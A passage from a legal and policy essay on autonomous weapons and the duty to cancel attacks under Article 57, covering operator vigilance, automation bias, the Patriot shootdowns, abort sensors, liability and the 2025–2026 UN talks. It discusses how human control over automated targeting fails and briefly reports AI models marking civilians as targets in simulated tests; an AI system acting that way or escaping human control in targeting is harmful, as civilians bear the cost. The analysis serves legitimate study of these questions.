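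Suppose the flight lasts 30 seconds, and the link takes two seconds in all to bring the picture to the operator and the command back to the bomb. The time left for the human steps is

30 − 5 − 2 = 23 seconds

That assumes the warning sign is visible from the moment of release. In the orchard strike, the two people pulled out the irrigation pipes 10 seconds into the fall. The pilot appeared to have 20 seconds left, but the same link and turning time would have reduced that to 13.

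If the pilot takes four seconds to notice the pipes, four to recognise the lorry as a farm vehicle and three to decide, the command goes out with two seconds to spare. If the pilot also has to ask the commander and the answer takes ten seconds, the command goes out eight seconds too late. A force that wants its pilots to be able to cancel therefore has to authorise them before the release and choose the empty field in advance.

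Having enough time does not by itself make success likely, because every step has to work. If each of the five steps independently has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding in time, the sequence succeeds only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Perfecting one step would raise this to 66 per cent.

A longer flight adds time to the budget, but only if someone is still paying attention.

### Why supervisors miss the change

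Norman Mackworth studied attention for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, when radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth described a test in which volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second for two hours. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened only occasionally. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each half hour after that. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest prevented the decline.

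*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), by Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews, reviews studies in which people found prolonged watching demanding. They dispute that boredom is to blame for lapses, and that people who care about the outcome will stay alert. The stakes may help a crew concentrate during the last thirty seconds, but by then the crew may have been watching for hours, as the team in Kabul had.

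Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied a different problem in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Volunteers made decisions about car journeys with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide for themselves than those who had worked without it. They had taken in the basic information about as well but understood less of the situation, which Endsley and Kiris attributed mainly to watching instead of doing. This would lengthen the second step in the time budget, because a supervisor may see the pipes as quickly as the pilot would but need longer to realise what they mean.

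Supervising several weapons at once makes it harder to intervene in an attack. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight. Each controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, their performance and awareness of the situation dropped significantly. The missiles largely flew themselves, so this limit came from keeping track of them and deciding when to step in.

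All these people knew that what they were looking for would appear. A drone crew may carry out dozens of strikes without seeing a reason to divert a bomb, and people are more likely to miss an event when it is rare.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, which the batteries' crews could have prevented. A Patriot has one mode in which its operator must approve each launch and another in which it fires automatically unless the operator stops it. The aircraft were military, so Article 57's civilian protections were not at issue, but the crews faced the same practical task of stopping an attack on the wrong target.

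On 23 March a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft seemed to be flying straight at the battery and did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they fired in self-defence, but the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew had limited information about the wider air traffic.

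Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the computer showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew could have vetoed the attack, but did not realise that it would proceed unless they did.

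Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ. Cummings, in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), treats the losses of the Tornado and the F/A-18 as failures to veto, and reports that operators had about ten seconds to reject the computer's solution. The British inquiry describes a crew that chose to fire on the Tornado. If the inquiry is right, the Tornado was lost because people approved a wrong recommendation, and only the F/A-18 was lost because operators did not use their veto.

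The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 report that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the war involved only nine engagements of ballistic missiles and about 41,000 allied sorties. A system that mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have raised about four false alarms, nearly half the number of real engagements. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

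### Approving attacks and vetoing them

In the debate on autonomous weapons, a person who must approve each attack is "in the loop", and one who watches and can intervene is "on the loop". The two arrangements differ most when the person does nothing, because the attack then goes ahead only if the person is "on the loop".

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed attacks, ten are on civilians. The operator fails to respond in time to one in five of the 100. When the operator does respond in time, they stop nine in ten of the attacks on civilians and allow all the lawful ones.

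| | Attacks on civilians | Attacks on lawful targets |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, one in five responses missed | 0.8 | 72 |
| Veto, one in five responses missed | 2.8 | 90 |
| Approval, three in five responses missed | 0.4 | 36 |
| Veto, three in five responses missed | 6.4 | 90 |

If an operator runs out of time to decide, a system that needs approval will not fire and can miss a lawful target, while a system that fires unless vetoed can hit civilians. A veto can therefore be reasonable for a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, because missing one could kill the crew and there may be no civilians nearby at sea. It is harder to justify for an attack on a lorry on a village road, where civilians are more likely to be present and missing a lawful target would probably do less harm.

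In *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper had twelve people control up to four simulated drones by hand, by approving the computer's proposals, or by vetoing proposals it would otherwise carry out. Approval had clear performance advantages over the other two methods. The study was small, and approval would lose much of its advantage if operators approved proposals without checking them, as some officers in Gaza reportedly did.

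In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp expect states to field weapons that normally act without people, and want commanders to keep a way of overriding them. Their example is a Soviet officer who declined to report a missile warning that the computers rated as highly reliable but that turned out to be false. They warn that people will hesitate to override a machine, and more so as it becomes more accurate. They also want to hold people responsible for unjustified overrides. If officers can be punished for wrongly stopping an attack, but not for letting the machine continue, they will hesitate even more.

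### Weapons that search for their own targets

An autonomous weapon can extend the interval between launch and impact from seconds to hours, and its user does not know which object it will hit. The Harpy can search for 2.5 hours, according to an account that Sari cites. If a weapon has no link to its user, nothing it detects can become apparent to anyone. A duty to cancel that depended only on the attacker's awareness would therefore never arise for the least supervised weapons.

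In the ICRC's view, the user must do most of the legal assessment before activating the weapon. The user must make sure that any strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time during the period of operation, would be lawful, allowing for foreseeable changes. This is practicable only within strict limits.

Limiting the area and duration of a weapon's search reduces the chance that it will meet a civilian vehicle it would mistake for a target. Suppose that such vehicles appear at random in a district, on average once for every 100 square kilometres searched for an hour. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for two hours would meet an average of 0.2 such vehicles, so the chance of meeting at least one is about 18 per cent (1 − e⁻⁰·²). Searching two square kilometres for half an hour reduces that chance to about 1 per cent.

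Limits on target type make such confusion rarer. The ICRC notes that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon programmed with the signature of a particular military submarine, whereas fleeing civilians may well be driving the same kind of truck as enemy soldiers. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present.

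These limits make it less likely that anyone will need to cancel an attack, but they do not provide a way to cancel one. That may hardly matter in a closed area of sea, but it matters in a village where one vehicle in a hundred has people in it. The ICRC therefore also wants users to be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time. Weapons that do not allow this would need an effective mechanism for destroying or neutralising themselves, with a back-up that deactivates them.

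The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's December draft, would have been easier to satisfy. Under this draft, states would limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and ensure that weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" destroy or deactivate themselves. The "or" would permit a weapon that nobody can deactivate, provided that it eventually destroys or deactivates itself. A timer limits how long a weapon can attack, but it cannot cancel an attack because a school bus has entered the area before the time runs out.

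The group has since revised the draft, and no version is binding. In November 2026 a review conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference gave the group two more years to write a text and postponed deciding whether that text will be binding.

A weapon that normally has a link to its user needs a rule for what to do if the link fails. If it continues the attack, the user can no longer cancel it, but if it breaks off, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. The better rule depends on the surroundings. Continuing may be acceptable against a warship far from other traffic. Where civilians may appear, however, a user who relied on the link to make the attack lawful has no good reason to let it continue without one.

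### Machines that can stop an attack but not start one

Sensors could also stop an attack without waiting for a person. The Harpy's automatic abort reacts only to the loss of the radar signal, not to danger to civilians, so the weapon would still dive on a radar emitting beside a crowded clinic. The Israeli SPICE-250 guided bomb recognises targets by comparing them with learned images. If the bomb cannot find its assigned target, its manufacturer lets the user's rules determine whether it may attack something else. Forbidding such substitute attacks would be one of the simplest automatic safeguards.

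More ambitious proposals have software look for reasons not to attack. Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) describes an "ethical governor" that blocks any attack that would break programmed rules. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018) proposes giving weapons just enough AI to recognise signs such as a red cross or a surrender and refrain from attacking, while people still choose the targets.

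This is attractive because wrongly stopping an attack does less direct harm than wrongly starting one, which may kill a farmer. It also fits the legal rule that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. A sensor on the bomb also needs no communications link. In the orchard strike, it could have turned the bomb away within a second of recognising the irrigation pipes, but only if it had been trained to recognise them.

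Suppose a force's crews approve 100 attacks, ten of which would hit civilians. Software stops six of those ten, so four still hit civilians. It also mistakenly stops five of the 90 lawful attacks, some of which the force can repeat.

However, stopping an attack can also cause harm. A launcher that escapes because of a false abort may fire on a town, and an interceptor that turns away from an incoming missile leaves the people below unprotected. A diverted bomb may also cause harm where it lands. The case for automatic aborts is therefore strongest when the target poses no immediate threat and the attackers have already chosen a safe place for the bomb to land.

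Enemies who discover an abort rule can exploit it. Sassòli and Quintin point out that nothing prevents an enemy from imitating the signs that make a machine hold fire. Feigning protected status to betray an opponent's trust can be perfidy, which the law prohibits, but Sassòli and Quintin leave open whether anyone can "invite the confidence" of a machine. Fighters who paint red crosses on their lorries can fool people too. But a force that cancels many attacks because of such tricks will be tempted to switch the software off.

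Software designed to detect danger to civilians will also have trouble determining how much danger is too much. Sari considers programming weapons to break off an attack as soon as they detect any risk of incidental harm, so that the software doesn't have to judge proportionality. This would make the weapons much less useful. It may be possible in some places to avoid all attacks that endanger civilians, but avoiding all damage to civilian objects is harder, since almost any target in a town is close to a wall or a parked car.

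The most serious objection is that crews may check less carefully if they know that software will stop a bad attack. Similarly, the breast-screening readers missed more cancers where the software had marked nothing. In the example, the software misses four in ten wrong attacks. If the crews came to rely on it and approved 25 attacks on civilians instead of ten, it would stop 15 and let ten through, as many as without the software.

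The ICRC holds that features such as self-deactivation or a sensor-based fuse do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. That seems right, because the sensor reacts only to what its makers anticipated, while the duty covers whatever becomes apparent during the attack. But the same duty may require a force to use a working abort sensor it already has. If there is time, the sensor can suspend the attack and alert a person, who decides whether to resume it. In the last few seconds of a bomb's fall there is no time for that, and any abort is final.

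## Whether a machine may verify a target, and who answers for relying on it

Lawyers disagree about whether software may determine that a lorry is a military objective and that an attack on it may go ahead, though few object to a sensor that turns a bomb away from civilians. Article 57 does not mention machines, so each side has to argue from what the article requires of people.

### Whether the law prescribes an analysis or an analyst

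Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions do not require human judgement. Jensen reasons that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, that its wording does not reserve that analysis for humans, and that machines may in future complete it as well as people do, or better. If these premises are true, an attacker may leave the analysis to a machine once the machine is good enough.

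Article 57(2)(a) binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people, so a person must answer for verifying the target. This does not establish that a person must perform every step of the verification. People often carry out their duties through others or through instruments, and a commander who must verify a target already relies on cameras, radar and analysts the commander has never met.

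Jensen's evidence from state practice is weaker. Jensen notes that states in the UN talks had not agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting targets, and concludes that no such requirement exists. Their disagreement shows that they had not added a new prohibition, but it doesn't settle what the existing words mean, which is the point in dispute. States' positions have also changed since 2020. The UN expert group adopted a report in September 2026 which, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. Jensen's narrower claim still holds, because states have not agreed that a person must exercise this judgement at the moment when a weapon selects its target.

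Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher defended autonomous weapons in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) by separating whether a weapon is unlawful in itself from whether a particular attack with it is unlawful. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still be lawful to use against tanks in a desert where there are no civilians. A rifle cannot recognise a civilian either, and Wood argued along similar lines in 2025 that the principle of distinction governs how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves.

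This is largely correct, although the law does ban weapons that nobody could direct at a specific military objective. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the idea that a machine can take over verification. If distinction governs how weapons are used, then the user has to do the distinguishing, for instance by finding out that the desert is empty. The machine's accuracy is one of the facts the user relies on.

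Jensen's third premise, that machines may perform as well as people, depends on how well people perform. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller accuses critics of autonomous weapons of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts on that reasoning. Real soldiers are biased, frightened and tired, and Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do.

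The Vincennes and Uruzgan cases support what Heller says about human judgement, but they don't show how a machine would have performed. Replacing the operator with a machine also leaves other fallible people to label the training data, choose the features and set the threshold. In Gaza, according to the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, pressure for more targets led the army to lower Lavender's threshold. A machine unaffected by stress would still have applied the lower threshold.

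### Whether compliance needs judgement that machines lack

The ICRC takes the opposing position. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it held that the rules on attacks require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry them out. It argued that the law binds people and that machines cannot make such judgements, so any AI used in an attack, whether in a weapon or in a decision-support system, must enable combatants to make them.

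Sharkey defended the last of these premises in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), arguing that robots lacked the vision to tell civilians from fighters, or to recognise someone who was wounded or surrendering. He also argued that the law offered no definition of a civilian that a programmer could code, because the Protocol mostly defines civilians as people who are not combatants, and that robots lacked the common sense to interpret a situation as a whole.

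Part of this premise no longer holds for current AI models, which can learn categories from examples without a coded definition, describe a scene in ordinary language, and correctly answer most multiple-choice questions about the law of war. Yet when Vals AI tested leading models on simulated battlefields in 2026, the models often marked civilians and surrendering soldiers as targets. The premise is therefore still a good reason not to let these models verify people as targets, but it is about present machines and could prove false for better ones.

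How much judgement an attack needs also depends on the target. A hostile air-defence radar is a military objective by its nature, so when the Harpy finds one, there is little left to judge except who or what is nearby. The ICRC accepts this distinction, and its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. A judgement that the bus is a military objective can be wrong an hour later, whereas a judgement about a tank usually lasts. This is why the ICRC would restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

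The same paper states that some of the ICRC's proposals go beyond existing law. It describes the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people as "additional and complementary" to the present rules. The ICRC's legal reason for the ban is that it finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would use them, and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

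Masahiro Kurosaki, a law professor whom Jensen quotes, objects that the focus on humans is "merely a product of the history" of the law and says lawyers should explore an alternative. But every treaty is a product of history and still binds its parties. Kurosaki and the ICRC are both partly arguing about what the law should become.

### What it means to select a target

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "select". Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to attack rocket launchers in the district around the orchard. The commander has selected launchers as a class, and the weapon will select a particular vehicle, so lawyers can truthfully say either that a person chose the target or that a machine did.

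Both can be right if, like Sari, we distinguish characterising a target legally from confirming which object is about to be hit. The commander made the legal characterisation in advance by deciding that launchers are military objectives, while the weapon matches what it detects to a particular vehicle. The duty to verify applies to that vehicle, so choosing the class of target well is not enough to fulfil it.

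If the commander knows that everything in the area that the weapon could match is a rocket launcher, the commander has in effect verified whichever vehicle it hits, even if no person has looked at it. Such knowledge may be possible for warships in a closed stretch of sea. Around the orchard, where farmers carry irrigation pipe on flatbed lorries, the commander has only an estimate of how often a match will be wrong, and that estimate does not verify any one vehicle.

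Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair of the UN expert group asked states whether the law always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, or whether people can sometimes exercise judgement beforehand. On the reasoning above, they can, but only where they can predict both what the weapon will treat as a target and what it will encounter.

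### Whether human choice matters when machines comply better

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argued in 2025 that human choice would still matter even if a machine verified targets more reliably than any person. One reason to agree is that the law of armed conflict permits attacks but never orders them, so a soldier may always spare a lawful target. In *Looking Back on the Spanish War*, George Orwell described an enemy soldier running along a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. Perfect compliance with the law would not have stopped a machine from shooting him.

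Preserving this choice could lead to more mistaken attacks on civilians. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes, people would mistakenly destroy 30 civilian homes and machines only ten. Keeping the people would mean 20 more homes destroyed, and it would be hard to justify that to the families by appealing to a human being's freedom to choose. Human discretion also allows soldiers to act out of revenge as well as mercy.

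The argument is stronger for enemy soldiers than for civilians. Soldiers who may lawfully be attacked depend on an opponent's restraint for any protection beyond the legal minimum, while civilians need the attacker to identify them correctly. People can also keep a good deal of choice without verifying every target, by deciding whether and where to attack and when to stop.

The argument is weak as a reading of Article 57, because the article exists to protect civilians and civilian objects, and a rule that led to more civilian deaths would defeat that purpose. The argument is stronger as a reason for states to agree on new law.

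### When a more accurate machine becomes a required precaution

If the purpose of Article 57 is accuracy, proof that a machine is more accurate might oblige attackers to use it. Quéguiner argues that a state must use the precision weapons it owns where it can. By the same logic, a force that has software that would prevent mistakes, and can use it in the time available, must use it or give a serious military reason for not doing so.

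It is less obvious what the force would be required to do with the software. In the table below, a force examines 1,000 civilian vehicles and 100 launchers. Its analysts mistake 5 per cent of the civilian vehicles for launchers, and its software mistakes 2 per cent. Each recognises 90 per cent of the launchers.

| Who identifies the vehicle | Civilian vehicles attacked | Launchers attacked |
|---|---|---|
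| Analysts alone | 50 | 90 |
| Software alone | 20 | 90 |
| Both must agree, judging separately | 1 | 81 |
| Software first, with analysts approving half its matches unchecked | 10.5 | 85.5 |

The software is better than the analysts, but the force hits the fewest civilian vehicles when it uses both. "Everything feasible" therefore favours adding the software to the analysts over replacing them. The figure of one vehicle optimistically assumes that the software and the analysts make unrelated mistakes, and requiring both to agree lets nine more launchers escape. On Wolf's reading of feasibility, a commander could weigh those launchers against the 19 civilian vehicles, but on the stricter reading the commander would need a good reason not to require agreement.

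Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI outperformed people, adding a person to it usually made the results worse. Those experiments measured overall performance, so they do not establish that the law will eventually require forces to take people out of the process. A reviewer who can only reject proposed targets cannot add a civilian to the list, however poor the reviewer's judgement. Such a reviewer can reduce accuracy only by rejecting lawful targets, and a force may accept that loss.

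If software became more accurate, the duty to take feasible precautions would restrict people's freedom to attack something the software had classified as civilian, but not their freedom to hold fire. Suppose a force had software that was right about the presence of children more often than its crews were. A crew that overrode the software's report of children without further evidence, as the crew in Uruzgan did with its analysts' report, would be neglecting a feasible precaution.

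The proof would have to cover the same kind of target in similar conditions, and no force has published field error rates that would allow such a comparison. But a force cannot avoid the duty by declining to test its software, because an error rate it could find by testing on past cases is reasonably available information.

### The operator who defers

Suppose an operator approves the attack on the orchard lorry because the software labelled it a launcher. Whether this mistake was excusable depends mainly on what else the operator could have done. An operator who could have called the patrol but did not has failed to do everything feasible, whereas one who called, was told that no local farm irrigates, and then approved the attack has probably made a reasonable mistake.

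Relying on software is not negligent in itself, just as it is not negligent for a pilot to rely on an altimeter. Reliance is reasonable when the software has a known record of accuracy on similar targets and the operator's own evidence is consistent with its output. An operator who knows nothing about that record has less excuse for deferring to the software, as does a commander who never supplied that information.

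A German case shows how much latitude a commander can get for relying on a single wrong source. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein had American aircraft bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had seized near Kunduz, Afghanistan. An informant had assured the Germans that only insurgents were present. The pilots offered to fly low over the crowd first as a warning, but Klein declined. Dozens of civilians died. Federal prosecutors closed their investigation in 2010 because Klein had believed no civilians were there, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the families' claims for compensation, finding no culpable breach of duty. The low pass looks like the kind of feasible check that Article 57 demands. If a court accepts one informant's word instead of that check, an officer who trusted well-tested software would be unlikely to be held liable.

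Criminal responsibility is even harder to establish, because an honest mistake of fact can negate the intent required for the crime of attacking civilians. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case that recklessness was enough, though negligence was not. The Rome Statute is usually read more strictly, as requiring that the person meant to attack civilians or knew that civilians would be attacked in the ordinary course of events.

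Statistics make that test difficult to apply. An officer might approve a list of 100 names knowing that about one in ten belongs to a civilian. The officer would believe that each person is probably a fighter, but if the errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one civilian is 99.997 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). Criminal courts normally judge each attack separately, and on that basis the officer intends to kill only fighters. A prosecutor could reply that someone who approves the whole list knows almost for certain that it will lead to attacks on civilians. That reply seems morally sound, but it would succeed only if a court were willing to treat approval of the list as the relevant act.

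### Commanders, designers and states

An operator's superiors often had more freedom to prevent the mistake. An operator given 20 seconds to check each name did not choose that limit. Experiments have repeatedly shown that people who are unsure and cannot check defer to machines, so a commander who creates those conditions can foresee the result. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

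Existing criminal law does not reliably shift blame from the operator to the commander. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known that their forces were committing crimes and failed to act. This requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. An operator who honestly believed the software may not have committed one, and a machine cannot commit one. The Statute also does not make failing to take precautions a crime in itself. The force can still discipline the commander, but it is the same institution that wanted the targets.

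Designers are harder still to hold liable. To convict an engineer of assisting a war crime, the International Criminal Court would normally have to find that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and someone who only trained a classifier badly is unlikely to meet that test. Civil claims face other barriers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose what they know about their software's errors, since responsibility then passes largely to the buyer.

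Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. An operator's use of software is such an act, so the state cannot avoid responsibility by attributing an error to the software. State responsibility also does not depend on proving an individual's intent. If one office knew that the software misread irrigation pipe and another approved the attack without knowing this, there may be no individual at fault, but the state still failed to do what was feasible.

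A state owes nothing for a mistake if it took every feasible precaution. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes making states liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if no individual was to blame. This would leave victims better off and give states a financial reason to improve their systems. The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to it.

### The draft text on judgement and automation bias

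The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, stated in its December 2025 draft that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. The draft did not require a person to approve each attack. It said that states "should" ensure such control, for example by having a human assess the legal obligations and by preventing a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters through learning in the field.

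The draft also stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots welcomed the attention to this bias as a threat to meaningful human control. Oddly, though, the clause on automation bias covers only autonomous weapons. It could protect against a user who trusts such a weapon too much when launching it, but it would not apply to officers who approve names one by one from a decision-support system's list, even though much of the evidence about automation bias is most relevant to their decisions.

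Acheson (2026) reported in January 2026, in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, that the chair had moved human judgement and control from the part of the text on existing law to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. That makes it easier to argue that existing law does not require them. According to a UN transcript, Turkey went further in September, telling the group that references to human judgement set no new legal standard.

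The report that the group adopted that month kept the requirement of human control but lost much of the detail. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and according to Human Rights Watch the deletions included references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A few weeks earlier, the ICRC had called the requirements of predictability and reliability essential to making human control meaningful. It had good grounds, because a commander who exercises judgement only before launch has to foresee what the weapon will do, which is impossible if the weapon is unpredictable.

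### American policy

The United States has regulated its own autonomous weapons since 2012 through Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They could exercise that judgement by deciding when, where and against what to use the weapon, without anyone having to approve each target. This is close to Jensen's view of the law.

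The directive relied mostly on procedure. Senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks. The deputy defence secretary could waive this review for urgent military need. The weapons also needed realistic testing. If they could not finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, they had to break off or seek the operator's input. The directive binds the department only as long as the department keeps it, and the Pentagon has a growing interest in these weapons. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

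### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

The parties to the Convention met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the expert group's work. Support for a treaty had grown. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (Automated Decision Research, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its members. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in some forum and about a dozen that oppose one.

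But the Convention works by consensus, so one party can block a decision. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. A clear majority that week backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, traces the proposal's wording through the last night. By about two in the morning the text was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

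The final decision is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the experts are to report back in 2028. It leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Without the reference to prohibitions and restrictions, the parties could fulfil the decision with a document that only restates existing law.

Russia and the United States have both argued that existing law is sufficient, according to a March Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Britain made the argument more fully in a 2019 statement, which Jensen quotes. It said that it saw no clear empirical evidence that the present rules were inadequate, and pointed out that weapons unable to meet them are already unlawful to use. It also argued that human control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's whole life, most of which a rule about the moment of target selection would miss. The British argument is reasonable for weapons that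 plainly cannot comply, but it does not help much with a weapon that complies in most attacks, because the present rules leave it unclear how much a person must know about each attack.

Supporters of new rules answer that the law leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The gap is real for individuals, because intent is hard to prove, but it is narrower for states than campaigners sometimes suggest.

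Opposition to binding rules in November extended beyond the two most prominent states. Stanciuc cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, which wanted firmer rules, gave way in the final hours because they feared getting nothing.

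Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to pursue one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the Convention had fallen short of what they wanted. Most countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States and Russia joined neither, and an autonomous weapons treaty made this way would probably not bind them.

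## Designing systems that support human judgement

A treaty on autonomous weapons is years away at best, so for now each armed force decides how to divide targeting work between people and machines. Much of that division depends on design details, such as what the software displays, in what order, and what happens if nobody responds.

A hypothetical example shows how much these details matter. Software has marked a warehouse as an ammunition store, with a score of 0.92, using a five-year-old satellite picture that shows military lorries at the gate. The army has since left, and a clinic has moved in.

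In a poorly designed system, the warehouse is number 14 on a list of 60 recommended targets, sorted by score. The reviewer sees the picture without its date, a green bar at 92 per cent, a sentence explaining that the lorries and the fence are typical of an ammunition store, and buttons to approve or reject. The reviewer looks carefully, agrees about the lorries and approves. A second reviewer sees that approval on the same page and approves too. Both are right about what the picture shows, so telling them to be more careful would not prevent the attack on the clinic.

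### Five levels of control

Sharkey ranks ways of dividing the work between people and machines by how much the person does. The table compares Sharkey's strict verdicts with a more flexible rule from Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (2020).

| Level | Who does what | Strict verdict | Flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Default |
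| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Exception for targets known in advance, or for predictable settings such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable | Exception for purely defensive systems aimed at objects, such as missile interceptors |
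| 5 | Software selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable | Ruled out, except within very strict limits of space and time |

Sharkey rejects level 3 because it invites automation bias. The evidence is an experiment by Mary Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when the computer was wrong. Sharkey also warns against ranked lists at level 2, because a hurried person may take the top target.

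Choosing from a list differs little from approving a suggestion. If the reviewer had to pick 20 of the 60 targets, the system would move up to level 2, but the force might well still bomb the clinic. It would be safer to have the reviewer approve targets after spending an hour with fresh pictures. Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control are more useful than the levels. The commander or operator should know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since the planning, take an active part, have time to deliberate, and have a quick way to stop the attack. No commander has ever had the "full" awareness Sharkey asks for, but all the information the warehouse's reviewers had was at least five years old.

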